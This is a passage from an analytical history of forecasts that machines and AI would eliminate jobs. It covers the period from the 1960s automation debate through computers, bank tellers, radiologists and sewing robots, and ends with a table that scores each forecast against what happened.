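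The economist Wassily Leontief criticised the report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He imagined a commission of horses meeting in 1907, shortly before the long rise in their numbers ended. It would have reported that horses were eating better and working shorter hours every year, and recommended more government spending to keep them all in work. But no amount of spending could have saved their jobs from the car, the lorry and the tractor. Leontief added that a horse that owned shares would have done very well.

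He meant that if machines became better and cheaper at most tasks, the problem would be how to divide income between people who owned machines and people who had only their labour to sell. The unemployment figures suggest that this wasn't happening in 1966, but the fable shows that the Commission had ruled out technological unemployment only for machines like those it already knew.

### The workers at the back of the queue

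Rising demand lowered unemployment for nearly everyone, but Black workers remained about twice as likely as white workers to be unemployed. In 1964 the unemployment rate was 9.8 per cent among workers whom officials classed as nonwhite, most of them Black, and 4.6 per cent among white workers. By 1969 the rates had fallen to about 6.4 and 3.1 per cent.

Machines contributed to this. The number of people working on American farms fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many of those who left were Black Southerners whom the cotton picker and other machines had replaced. They reached the cities as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they might have got. The Commission wrote that too many had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Discrimination kept Black workers out of other jobs. AT&T, for example, hired no Black operators until after 1940, by which time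 60 per cent of its telephones had dials and the entry-level jobs were disappearing.

Coal mining employment fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, and many miners lived in Appalachian valleys with no other large employer. A tax cut that created jobs in Detroit or Los Angeles did little to help a fifty-year-old miner who could not sell his house to move there.

The Commission did not think that demand alone would solve these problems. It proposed that the government spend $2 billion to create 500,000 public jobs in hospitals, schools and parks for people who could not find other work, enough for about one in six of the unemployed. It wanted more generous unemployment pay, which then replaced only about 35 per cent of a worker's former earnings. It also asked Congress to study a minimum income for every family. *The Triple Revolution* had demanded something similar two years earlier, but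 the Commission's reason was that a rich country could afford to end poverty.

Falling unemployment made these proposals seem less urgent. Congress did not set up the permanent jobs programme. A bill to guarantee a minimum income to families with children passed the House of Representatives in 1970 but failed in the Senate.

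## Computers and the predicted end of jobs, 1978–2019

In 1971 Intel put a computer's processor on a single chip. By the end of the decade microprocessors were cheap enough to go into a typewriter or a till, and many writers expected them to eliminate the office jobs that had absorbed workers from farms and factories. By 1980 clerical workers made up one in five American employees, up from just under one in ten in 1940, according to Hunt and Hunt's *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (1986).

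### Five million unemployed in Britain

The gloomiest forecasts of the late 1970s were British. *Is a Machine After Your Job?*, by the socialist writer Harman, collects several. Researchers for a television programme thought microchips could put three to four million people out of work. ASTMS, a white-collar union, predicted five million unemployed by the mid-1990s even if the government did everything possible to expand the economy. A secret report to the government, which Harman quotes from the *Financial Times* of November 1978, forecast unemployment of 10 to 15 per cent, about as high as the peak of the 1930s.

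These forecasts were less independent than they looked. Clive Jenkins, the union's general secretary, and Barrie Sherman, its research director, predicted five million unemployed in their book *The Collapse of Work* (1979). A Government of Canada review (1979) concluded that if they were right, Canada would have 2.5 million people out of work by 1990, but the actual number was about 1.2 million.

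British unemployment passed three million in 1982, and the rate peaked at nearly 12 per cent in 1984, inside the secret report's range. The government had raised interest rates to bring down inflation, the pound had risen, and factories closed in large numbers in 1980 and 1981. Most of them had bought little that ran on a microprocessor, so the chip was not the main reason for the rise in unemployment. By the mid-1990s British offices had far more computers, and about 2.4 million people were unemployed, half the union's figure.

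In the United States, Levitan and Johnson (1982) correctly predicted in *The future of work* that the cost of investment and other constraints would prevent any revolutionary loss of jobs. They made this calmer forecast in the middle of the worst American recession since the 1930s, when clerical employment had just fallen for the first time in at least a quarter of a century.

### Leontief and Duchin's projections

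Wassily Leontief, who had told the fable of the horses in 1966, later made projections that people could check. He and the economist Faye Duchin published *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000* in 1984. They used an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of its own product. The calculation had four steps:

1. They took a government forecast of final demand, *d*, which is what households, public bodies and investors would buy from each industry.
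2. Industries also buy from one another, so total output, *x*, has to cover both: *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *A* is the table. Solving for *x* gives every industry's output, including, say, the steel that goes into cars.
3. They multiplied each industry's output by the number of secretaries, machinists and so on that it needed per unit.
4. They reduced those numbers by their own estimates of the labour that computers and robots would save.

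One forecast assumed that a word processor saved 80 per cent of the labour of typing, that typists did nothing but type, and that 70 per cent of typists would have one by 1990. Offices would then need 56 per cent fewer typists for the same output (0.8 × 1 × 0.7). Secretaries spent only about 39 per cent of their time typing, so the predicted saving for them was 22 per cent.

Hunt and Hunt pointed out that the 80 per cent figure came from the most optimistic available source, an article in a management magazine. Another source had found a saving of 20 per cent at a research organisation, which would have reduced the need for typists by only 14 per cent. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that word processors would cause no lasting increase in typing. Hunt and Hunt thought this untenable, because people ask for more drafts when a new one is so easy to produce.

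| Thousands of US jobs | 1982 | Projected for 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office machine operators | 811 | 224 | −72% |
| Bank tellers | 494 | 404 | −18% |
| Secretaries | 4,951 | 4,592 | −7% |
| All clerical workers | 18,032 | 17,786 | −1% |
| Cashiers | 1,568 | 2,186 | +39% |
| Farmers and farm workers | 3,270 | 4,761 | +46% |
| All jobs | 107,284 | 143,753 | +34% |

The model allowed for technical progress only in computers and robots, so it projected that feeding a growing population would take more farm workers. Nobody believed this projection, and farm employment in fact kept falling.

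The office projections were partly right. In the government's household survey, the number of secretaries fell from about 3.9 million in 1983 to 3.4 million in 1995, a steeper fall than Leontief and Duchin had projected. But the total number of clerical workers rose from about 16.4 million to 18.4 million. Clerical employment grew half as fast as total employment, so its share of jobs fell, though much more slowly than in the model.

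Leontief and Duchin calculated that fast automation would save the work of about 20 million people in 2000, compared with an economy that stopped automating in 1980. The economy without automation would have needed more workers than the country had, so this was not a forecast of 20 million unemployed. According to a summary of their book by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, they concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the change to the new technology went smoothly. Unemployment that year was 4 per cent, but this is little evidence that the model was accurate, because the projections in the table come from a version that scaled demand to give everybody a job.

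### Rifkin's "The End of Work"

The American writer Jeremy Rifkin expected a much larger loss. In *The End of Work* (1995) he argued that computers and robots were replacing people in nearly every sector at once, so no growing service sector would absorb workers who lost factory jobs. According to an archive of predictions at Elon University, he estimated that as many as 90 million jobs in an American labour force of 124 million were potentially vulnerable. He listed secretaries, receptionists, bank tellers, telephone operators, librarians and middle managers among the occupations "destined for virtual extinction". He hoped that publicly funded voluntary and community organisations would provide new work.

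Rifkin's phrase "potentially vulnerable" describes what machines might do and gives no date, but he also wrote that unemployment and underemployment were already growing daily in North America, which was wrong at the time. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, replied with figures showing that since 1991 the American economy had lost 14 million jobs and created 15.5 million.

The years after Rifkin's book were a good test of its argument, because productivity growth, slow since the early 1970s, picked up in the second half of the 1990s. Unemployment fell to its lowest rate in thirty years, when it should have risen if faster progress left people without work. About 125 million Americans had jobs in 1995, 137 million in 2000 and 157 million in 2019. Of the occupations on his list, telephone operators have nearly disappeared, while receptionists, librarians and middle managers are still plentiful.

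### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

Until about 2005 most economists thought computers could take over only routine tasks, those a programmer could write down as rules. Driving a car or reading an X-ray seemed safe from automation because nobody could say exactly how people did it. Machine learning weakened this argument, because a program could now learn its own rules from examples. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, tried to estimate which American jobs this would let machines do.

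1. They took 702 occupations from a US government database that rates the skills each one requires.
2. With other machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they were confident that computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if they were confident that it could not.
3. They chose nine skill ratings for things that machines still did badly. Three concerned dexterity and work in cramped spaces, two concerned originality and art, and four concerned dealing with people, such as persuading them or caring for them.
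4. They trained a classifier, a program that learned from the 70 examples how the chance of a 1 depended on the nine ratings.
5. They applied it to all 702 occupations, which gave each a probability between 0 and 1, and called anything above 0.7 high risk.

The high-risk occupations employed 47 per cent of American workers. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two".

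Newspapers often reported this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. They left out wages, the price of the machines, regulation and demand. A score of 0.98 for bank tellers means that the occupation closely resembles those the researchers had labelled 1, not that 98 per cent of tellers will lose their jobs. The classifier did not produce the date, because none of the nine ratings refers to time.

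Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by hiding half the labels and having it predict them. It ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about nine times in ten. This shows only that the program could reproduce the researchers' opinions. If they overestimated what machines could do when they labelled the 70 occupations, the scores for the other 632 were too high as well.

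### The reply from tasks

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Bookkeeping clerks, for instance, had a score of 0.98, yet only about a quarter of them could do their jobs without working in a group or dealing with people face to face. Arntz and her co-authors used an international survey in which workers reported their tasks to estimate how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with those tasks among American workers. They then used the result to score each job individually. The share of jobs scoring above 0.7 fell to 9 per cent, both in the United States and on average across 21 rich countries.

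The two figures conflict less than they seem to. Arntz and her co-authors started from Frey and Osborne's scores, so their estimate also depends on the 70 labels. Their method also pulls estimates towards the middle. If reported tasks explain only part of the difference between a job scored 0.95 and one scored 0.05, the predicted scores will bunch together and few will pass 0.7, whatever machines can do. They were right that jobs within an occupation differ, but neither their 9 per cent nor Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent is a count of future job losses.

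Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, at the OECD, later compared a set of scores derived from the same 70 labels with changes in employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew even in the high-risk occupations, by about 6 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent in the low-risk ones. The scores therefore gave some indication of which jobs would do worse.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics took the occupations that well-known writings on automation gave as examples of jobs in danger, and compared their growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with its projections for 2019–29. It found little sign that job losses were speeding up. Some of those writings had also used careless figures. Writers who counted three million truck drivers as at risk from self-driving trucks had included delivery and sales drivers. Only 1.7 million people drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers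 around building sites. However, part of the bureau's evidence is its own projections, which Frey and Osborne had argued lag behind technology.

Both checks use employment figures that stop before the language models of the 2020s, and Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs to 2033.

### Bank tellers

Leontief and Duchin expected fewer bank tellers by 1995, Rifkin expected almost none, and Frey and Osborne gave tellers one of their highest scores for likelihood of automation. The econlife article *Creative destruction from ATMs* (2015) reports that the number of tellers in the United States rose from 500,000 to 527,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of cash machines, which had seemed certain to replace them, rose from 60,000 to 352,000.

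Bessen explained why in an article for the IMF (2015). Cash machines cut the number of tellers needed to run an average city branch from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of city branches rose by 43 per cent.

Bessen's example has become a popular case of machines creating jobs. It shows convincingly that cheaper branches limited the loss of teller jobs, but it is weaker evidence that cash machines added jobs. City branches had 65 per cent as many tellers each as before, and there were 43 per cent more branches, so on these figures the total number of tellers in city branches fell by about 7 per cent. The small national increase must have come from elsewhere or from the slightly different dates of the figures. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of tellers grew by 5 per cent, while total American employment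 grew by more than a quarter. Governments had also lifted old restrictions on where banks could open branches, which would have encouraged expansion even without the machines.

The growth lasted a few more years. FRED's *Employed full time*, a government data series, shows full-time tellers rising from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007. Then customers began to bank online and deposit cheques by photographing them with a phone. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but customers now had less reason to visit, and banks began to close branches.

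There were 502,700 bank tellers in 2016, according to CareerPlanner, a careers website. The official projection at the time was a loss of 41,700 jobs by 2026. By 2025 the number had fallen to 339,200, a loss almost four times as large, according to *Tellers*, a page in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook. The pandemic probably hastened the fall by closing branches and pushing customers online. The bureau now projects 294,500 tellers in 2035, as machines take on tasks such as issuing bank cards and one teller serves several branches by video. It still expects 26,800 openings a year to replace people who leave, so banks could make most of the projected cuts without dismissing anyone.

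People who predicted in the 1980s and 1990s that tellers would disappear were right that machines would hand out cash, but they misjudged demand for branches and overlooked tellers' other duties, such as sorting out problems and selling loans. Anyone who concluded from the years before 2007 that tellers were safe was also wrong, because the demand for branches that had protected their jobs could fall.

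### Radiologists

Frey and Osborne's classifier gave physicians and surgeons a 0.4 per cent probability of being automated, which placed them among the safest occupations. Three years later, Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, whom he compared to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. The New Republic quotes him as adding that "we've got plenty of radiologists already". He allowed at most ten years for his forecast to come true, a period that ended in 2026.

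The number of practising American radiologists grew by about 10 per cent over the decade, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 open job advertisements for them, a fifth of them more than 60 days old. Lohr (2025) reports in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had risen by 55 per cent to more than 400 by 2025. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year.

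The training figure comes from Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, which also gives average pay as $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real gain was much smaller. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports average pay of $571,000 for 2025, a 9 per cent rise on the year before, so the $520,000 figure probably describes 2024.

Hinton was partly right about the technology. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and companies have since built models for hundreds of other conditions. But most detect only one thing in one kind of scan, so a radiologist would have to use dozens to get through a day's work. Accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans the developers did not use, because equipment and patients differ.

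By 2010 radiologists were reading about three-quarters of American mammograms with the help of older detection software, for which the government health insurer Medicare paid extra. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using the software did 20 per cent more biopsies but did not detect more cancers.

Radiologists have adopted the newer tools unevenly. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models across its departments, including one that measures kidneys and saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48 per cent of radiologists nationwide used AI. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) found that the tools still needed too much checking to relieve the staff shortage.

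Better software alone would not have replaced the radiologist, because rules and insurance also limit the use of software without a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, since one hidden fault could harm thousands of patients. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. One of the few programs allowed to work alone checks for eye damage from diabetes. It has to reject blurred photographs and send those patients to a specialist, and its maker promises to pay for its mistakes.

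Hinton also treated reading scans as the whole job. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that the radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If software had taken over all the interpretation, each hospital could have done the same work with 64 per cent of its radiologists, or kept them all if the work grew by 56 per cent. These other duties give radiologists some protection, but less than people who cite the study tend to suggest. They don't protect the many radiologists who now read scans from home all day and seldom speak to a patient.

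Demand did grow. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one in Vancouver got through almost twice as many CT scans. Nobody lost their job, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent, partly because doctors ordered more scans when results took a day and a half instead of three days. Case loads rose by another 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. An ageing population accounts for some of that, so the growth does not prove that AI creates its own demand. Hinton's clearest mistake was his forecast of demand, in his remark about having plenty of radiologists.

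There is also a shortage of the technologists who operate the scanners. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) estimates that the San Francisco area, which has 2,920 technologists, is short of about 600. Jones, who runs training programmes for a hospital there, worries that AI may take over the routine work on which beginners learn, but gives no figures on beginners' jobs.

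Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together within a few years, with each radiologist becoming much more efficient. Whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists depends on whether the number of scans keeps growing as fast as the number each radiologist can read.

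## Robots that sew: forecasts and results, 1982–2026

In 2013, Frey and Osborne listed dexterity among the things that machines still did badly, and sewing is a good test of it. Singer patented his sewing machine in 1851, yet people still guide nearly every seam in the world's clothes. Governments and companies have been trying to use robots for that work since the early 1980s.

### Why people still guide the cloth

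A sewing machine forms each stitch by itself, but it can only sew the cloth that somebody puts under the needle. To join two plies, or layers of cloth, an operator:

1. lifts one piece off a stack without bringing up the piece below it;
2. lays it down and smooths out the wrinkles;
3. places the second piece on top so that the edges match;
4. feeds both under the needle and steers them, so that the seam stays the same distance from the edge;
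5. turns or folds the work for the next seam, or passes it on.

Cloth is hard for a robot to handle. 易 (2026) explains in *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人* that cloth wrinkles or slips if the robot grips it a little too hard or too lightly, and that a grip that works on one material may fail on the next. Robots are better with things that keep their shape. BMW, for example, has used a humanoid robot to pick up and place sheet-metal parts at an American car plant.

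Steering the cloth is probably the hardest step to copy. The machine's teeth pull the lower ply forward while a metal foot presses on the upper one, so the upper ply tends to lag, and edges that matched at the start of a seam drift apart. An operator feels this and holds one ply back with a fingertip. A robot has to detect the drift, work out a correction and make it while the cloth keeps moving. At 50 stitches a second, each 2.5 millimetres long, the cloth travels 125 millimetres a second, and a correction that takes a tenth of a second comes five stitches late.

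T-shirts are made of knitted fabric, which is harder for robots to sew than woven cloth because it stretches. Palaniswamy Rajan, who runs the American robotics company SoftWear Automation, described the T-shirt to The Business of Fashion as "a simple garment but a complex fabric".

### Japan's unmanned plant

Japan's government began a national programme to automate sewing in 1982. The programme's engineers worked on every stage, from preparing the cloth to controlling a whole factory by computer. *Activités de R. et D. au Japon* (Ministère de l'expansion industrielle régionale, 1986) describes Canadian visits to the laboratories.

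The programme had most trouble joining flat pieces into a garment. *Report on achievements of research and development of an automatic sewing system* (1989) lists the collar and shoulder seams, sewn just before the sleeves are attached, as difficult to automate. The engineers turned to special devices that could sew in three dimensions.

Two years later the programme reported that the equipment at a test plant in Tsukuba had met every goal, and that the results promised the "unmanned plant" the clothing trade had long awaited (*Achievement report for fiscal 1990*, 1991). But the programme was evaluating its own work, and a test plant does not have to make a profit or change styles every few weeks.

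Manufacturers moved their sewing to countries with lower wages, and no unmanned clothing industry developed. The share of American clothing made in the United States fell from 50 per cent in 1994 to about 3 per cent in 2015, according to Robohub's *Sewing a mechanical future* (2018). Cheap labour had similarly kept the power loom out of Ulster's linen trade.

### Stiff cloth, fast cameras and glue

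In 2016 Jonathan Zornow, an economics graduate with no background in robots or textiles, tried stiffening the cloth. His company, Sewbo, treated the pieces with a water-soluble plastic that made them about as rigid as cardboard. An ordinary robot arm could then feed them through an ordinary sewing machine, and warm water washed the plastic out afterwards. Sewbo used this method to make a T-shirt that it called the first garment sewn by a robot.

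Stiff cloth doesn't slip or stretch, but the method adds a coating and a wash to every garment. IEEE Transmitter (2017) noted that the robot still could not fully fold fabric. ARM Institute's *Robotic Assembly of Garments* describes a project that demonstrated a similar process at a military clothing factory and later adapted it for medical gowns and face masks. Zornow told Robohub that a T-shirt takes 10 to 20 steps and a dress shirt up to 80, and that full automation would take "a very long time, if ever".

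SoftWear Automation left the cloth soft and tried to improve the machine's vision instead. American law requires the armed forces to buy uniforms made in the United States, where skilled sewing workers were becoming scarce. So the Pentagon's research agency gave about $1.75 million to a team at Georgia Tech. The goal, as The Robot Report quotes it, was factories with "zero direct labor". The team's work led to the founding of SoftWear in 2012.

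SoftWear's machines, called Sewbots, film the cloth at 1,000 frames a second and follow individual threads. In the example above, the cloth would move only an eighth of a millimetre between frames. Small motorised fingers adjust the cloth as it goes through the sewing machine. On the rest of the line, suction flattens the pieces, and rollers, pincers and arms carry them past a row of sewing machines that each stitch one seam (Quinn, 2019, *Machines drive textile industry comeback bid in South*).

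CreateMe, another American company, uses glue instead of stitches. A robot that glues has to align two pieces and press them together, but it doesn't have to steer them past a needle. It still has to pick up and flatten each piece, and the join has to stretch with the cloth and survive washing.

### The T-shirt factory in Arkansas

In 2017 the Chinese manufacturer Tianyuan Garments, which made clothes for Adidas, announced that it would install SoftWear's machines in a factory in Little Rock, Arkansas. FashionUnited's *New autonomous factory with ‘Sewbots’ set to open in US* reported plans for 21 fully automated lines and a T-shirt every 22 seconds. The lines were due to be fully operational by the end of 2018, according to TexData's *Big order for Softwear Automation's fully automated sewing workline*. Tianyuan's chairman said that each shirt would cost 33 cents, so even the cheapest labour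 market in the world could not compete.

If each line had made a shirt every 22 seconds, day and night, the factory would have produced about 30 million a year. At 33 cents a shirt, that comes to $9.9 million, or nearly $25,000 for each of the 400 workers the company planned to hire. The 33 cents therefore probably covered only wages, not cloth or machines.

The plan soon shrank. In March 2019, Quinn reported that the factory would have up to 24 Sewbots, compared with the 330 The Robot Report had given, and would make 1.2 million T-shirts a year. SoftWear now said only that a machine-made shirt could cost less than $3.

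| | Plan of 2017 | Plan of March 2019 | Factory in mid-2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 330, in 21 lines | Up to 24 | Automated line still in development |
| Robot-made T-shirts a year | About 30 million at full speed | 1.2 million | No production reported |
| Workers | 400 | 400 | About 160 |

The factory that opened in March 2018 employed people to sew. Arkansas Online's *Made in Little Rock* (2019) describes 150 to 160 employees making Adidas clothes and says the company had sent supervisors to China for training. The state governor visited in May 2019 and tried sewing with the workers. The Arkansas Economic Development Commission's *Gov. Asa Hutchinson tours newly opened Tian Yuan Garments in Little Rock* (2019) still described Tianyuan as a partner in developing an automated T-shirt line. The company was expanding, but its next addition was a printing line with about ten operators,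 according to Arkansas Business' *Tian Yuan Offers Details of Little Rock Expansion*.

SoftWear had trouble with knitted fabric. "We anticipated two years and it's taken us five," Rajan later told The Business of Fashion, when the company's T-shirt factory still had no location. By then SoftWear had also decided not to sell or lease its robots, which it had offered for rent from $5,000 a month in February 2019 (Robotics & Automation News, 2019). The company had raised more than $44 million by August 2025, according to RetailBoss.

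The forecast therefore failed because the machines could not do what it predicted, and its claims about cost were never tested. Rajan made a larger forecast in 2019, hoping that within five years Sewbots would make a quarter of the four billion T-shirts sold each year in the United States. That would have required more than 800 factories of the size then planned for Little Rock.

### Robots on Chinese shirt lines

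The most advanced sewing robots in regular factories are now Chinese. In October 2026 Aitu launched a humanoid robot called Aini, whose AI model it trained on about 100,000 hours of sewing data. Aitu is a subsidiary of Jack Technology, the world's largest seller of industrial sewing machines. According to 易, the company says that seven of these robots and other new equipment cut the number of workers on one shirt line from 40 to 12, and that the line makes 1,000 plain shirts in a 20-hour day.

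These robots mostly load machines. In *时装厂来了机器人裁缝*, 叶 (2026) describes watching one at the fashion company Peacebird, which had eight on trial. It picked up a piece of a shirt cuff, turned, put the piece on an automatic sewing machine and nudged it into place, using two red dots on the cloth to help it aim. The sewing machine then pulled in the cloth and sewed the seam without anyone steering. Engineers have avoided much of the steering problem by giving the robot flat pieces with seams that a machine can sew along a fixed path. The Chinese state broadcaster CRI (2026) reported that a similar robot and automatic machine at another Chinese company, Chenfeng, had run steadily for seven months by November.

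Peacebird's robots make cuffs, collars and front plackets, which belong to the simplest class of sewing operations. That class covers more than 70 per cent of the operations in making clothes, so the robots could be used much more widely without handling harder ones. They still do poorly with mesh, folded hems and three-dimensional seams. The Japanese engineers also had trouble with three-dimensional seams in the 1980s.

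Aitu's robots work at 50 to 70 per cent of a person's speed, by the company's own figures. In *巧手机器人齐上阵 智能缝制提质增效* (朱, 贺 and 许, 2026), its chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, says that one robot working around the clock does as much in a day as two or three workers. At the stated speeds, 24 hours of robot work equals only 1.5 to 2.1 eight-hour shifts. On the shirt line, seven robots working 20 hours would replace about 9 to 12 shifts, so automatic cutting and delivery probably replaced most of the 28 workers no longer needed there.

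Reliability also limits the robots. In tests at Chenfeng, they succeeded 90 to 96 per cent of the time on five shirt operations. If a dress shirt needed 80 steps and a robot got each one right 96 per cent of the time, only about 4 shirts in 100 would be finished without a person stepping in. At 99 per cent, about 45 would. Technicians also have to set the robot up and deal with faults, and a robot that has learned to sew shirts may need retraining for trousers.

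An Aini costs 308,000 yuan, about five years' wages for a Chinese migrant factory worker. Aitu expects it to pay for itself in about two years where wages are average. If it replaced 1.5 to 2.1 workers, the wages saved would cover its price in roughly two and a half to three and a half years, not counting repairs. Savings on recruitment and social insurance would shorten that time. Jack Technology warned investors in October that robots brought in very little of its revenue or profit, and that their large-scale use was uncertain.

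Even so, factories are using the machines in 2026, as they were not in 2017. Aitu opened a robot factory in November and plans to add a second production line in 2027, which would bring its capacity to 10,000 robots a year. Chinese clothing companies have a strong reason to buy robots. By an industry estimate, they are short of 20 to 30 per cent of the workers they need, and young people do not want the jobs. Californian tomato growers bought harvesters for a similar reason, once they could no longer hire braceros. Zhang, who sells the machines, forecasts that they will be able to do most steps of making clothes on their own in about ten years, a longer timeline than Tianyuan's chairman gave.

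### The forecast for Cambodia and Viet Nam

In July 2016 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published a much broader forecast. *ASEAN in Transformation* (Chang, Rynhart and Huynh, 2016) put 88 per cent of wage workers in Cambodia's textile, clothing and footwear industry, and 86 per cent in Viet Nam's, at high risk of automation. In the wider study, the ILO gave the period as "the next couple of decades", or until about 2036. It also said that mass displacement was not imminent, as UN News reported in *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce*.

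The ILO's researchers matched Frey and Osborne's scores for American occupations to the jobs in each country's labour surveys, which helps explain why the percentages were so high. Most people in a garment factory have the same occupation, sewing-machine operator, so a single score above the cut-off classed most of them as high risk. The scores also left out wages, though Cambodian wages were a small fraction of American ones.

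Cambodia's industry employed 749,000 people in 2012, and Viet Nam's employed 2.6 million in 2013. If the percentages applied to all of them, about 660,000 people in Cambodia and 2.2 million in Viet Nam had jobs at high risk. Sewing robots could have taken very few of those jobs in the first ten years, because for most of that time no factory could buy one that made clothes reliably.

Chang and colleagues expected South-East Asian jobs to disappear because companies would install robots in China, Europe and the United States, close to customers, and buy less from Asia. They thought robots were unlikely to replace workers inside South-East Asian factories. They calculated that an American manufacturer who bought sewing robots in 2016 would save $180,000 over five years, and they pointed to automated shoe factories as an early sign of the shift.

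That part of the forecast has not held up well in Europe and the United States. SoftWear's T-shirt lines did not start on time. Adidas announced in 2019 that it would close its two robotic shoe factories, in Germany and the United States, and use some of the technology at its Asian suppliers. The factories made shoes with woven uppers well, but they could not make the Stan Smith or the Superstar, two of Adidas's best sellers, because people or different robots have to stitch the leather pieces together.

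China now looks more like the forecast, but Aitu also exports its robots to Viet Nam. If those sales grow, Vietnamese sewers will face competition from robots in their own factories, which Chang and colleagues considered unlikely. Cambodia's industry still depends on large numbers of workers. The Star's *Cambodia's garment industry needs AI, robotics to stay competitive* (August 2026) urged it to move beyond labour-intensive production. The ILO's warning could still come true by 2036, but nearly all the automation that failed to happen in the first decade would have to happen by then.

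### Women's jobs in Bangladesh

Reports from Bangladesh in July 2026 seem to show a different result. The Daily Star's *Women built the RMG might. Now they are losing ground* (2026) attributes women's losses in the ready-made garment industry to automation, layoffs, bias against women and skills gaps. According to IANS's *Women losing jobs in Bangladesh's ready-made garment industry* (2026), women made up about 80 per cent of the workforce between 1980 and 1994, 70 per cent in 2005 and 53 per cent in both 2021 and 2023.

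If the whole workforce grew by more than about half, the number of women employed rose even as their share fell from 80 to 53 per cent. The new robots cannot have caused the fall in share, which had reached 53 per cent five years before Aitu launched its model.

Older kinds of machinery may well have contributed. IANS reports that some new machines need skills that women workers have had less chance to learn. Owners also want to run expensive machines through the night, and many prefer not to put women on night shifts because of safety worries. In these cases the machine still needs an operator, but the employer hires a man. A Bangladeshi woman can therefore lose her work to someone at the same factory, unlike English binders, who lost work to the sewing machine because the new jobs were in other counties.

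The recent layoffs in Bangladesh probably owe more to lost orders than to automation. Singsit (2026), in *Data shows 20,000 Bangladesh RMG workers laid off in first half 2026*, reports that at least 20,000 workers were laid off in six months, most of them from garment factories. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Bangladesh* describes factories closing amid several crises, including a fall in export orders. A factory that automates keeps making clothes with fewer people, so closures suggest a loss of customers, which also left machines idle in the 1930s.

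Rising wages can lead to job losses by closing a factory that was barely breaking even, or by making it worthwhile for its owner to buy a machine that was not worth the price before. Telling these losses apart would require data on each factory's output, hours and pay before and after it bought the machine, because a national count of layoffs combines them.

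## Why the forecasts went wrong, and which came true

Forecasts that machines would end a particular kind of work often came true, but those that predicted too little work for everybody have so far been wrong.

### Forecasts and results

A dash in the table means that the forecaster made no clear claim on that point.

| Forecast | Technology | Date | Jobs in the occupation | Total work | Pay or hours |
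|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinners, 1770s: machines will take our work | Right | – | Right | – | – |
| Lancashire weavers, 1811–12: machines will cheapen our labour | Right | – | – | – | Right |
| Compensation theorists, 1820s: displaced workers will find work at once | – | Too early | – | Right in the end | – |
| Etzler, 1833: no more toil within ten years | Wrong | Wrong | – | Wrong | Wrong |
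| A French newspaper reader, 1845: the sewing machine will ruin seamstresses | Right | – | Partly right | – | – |
| Robert Louis Stevenson, about 1880: electric light will replace lamplighters | Right | – | Right | – | – |
| Keynes, 1930: much higher living standards and a 15-hour week by 2030 | Right | Right on living standards | – | Right that mass unemployment would pass | Wrong on hours |
| Southern forecasts, 1936: a machine will soon pick the cotton and leave millions idle | Right | Too early | Right | Wrong | – |
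| Simon, 1960: machines will do any human work within twenty years, but people will keep their jobs | Wrong | Too early | – | Right | – |
| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964: fewer and fewer people will be able to earn a living | Wrong | – | – | Wrong | – |
| William Martin, 1966: machines will cancel farm workers' gains from the end of the bracero programme | Right for some crops | – | Right | – | Right |
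| ASTMS, 1979: five million unemployed in Britain by the mid-1990s | Partly right | Wrong | – | Wrong | – |
| Leontief and Duchin, 1984: slightly fewer office jobs by 1995 | Partly right | Partly right | Right on secretaries, wrong on clerical workers as a whole | – | – |
| Rifkin, 1995: telephone operators will disappear | Right | – | Right | – | – |
| Rifkin, 1995: there will be too few jobs to go round | Partly right | – | – | Wrong | – |
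| Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five or ten years | Partly right | Too early | Wrong | – | – |
| Tianyuan, 2017: robots will sew T-shirts in Arkansas by the end of 2018 | Wrong | Too early | – | – | – |

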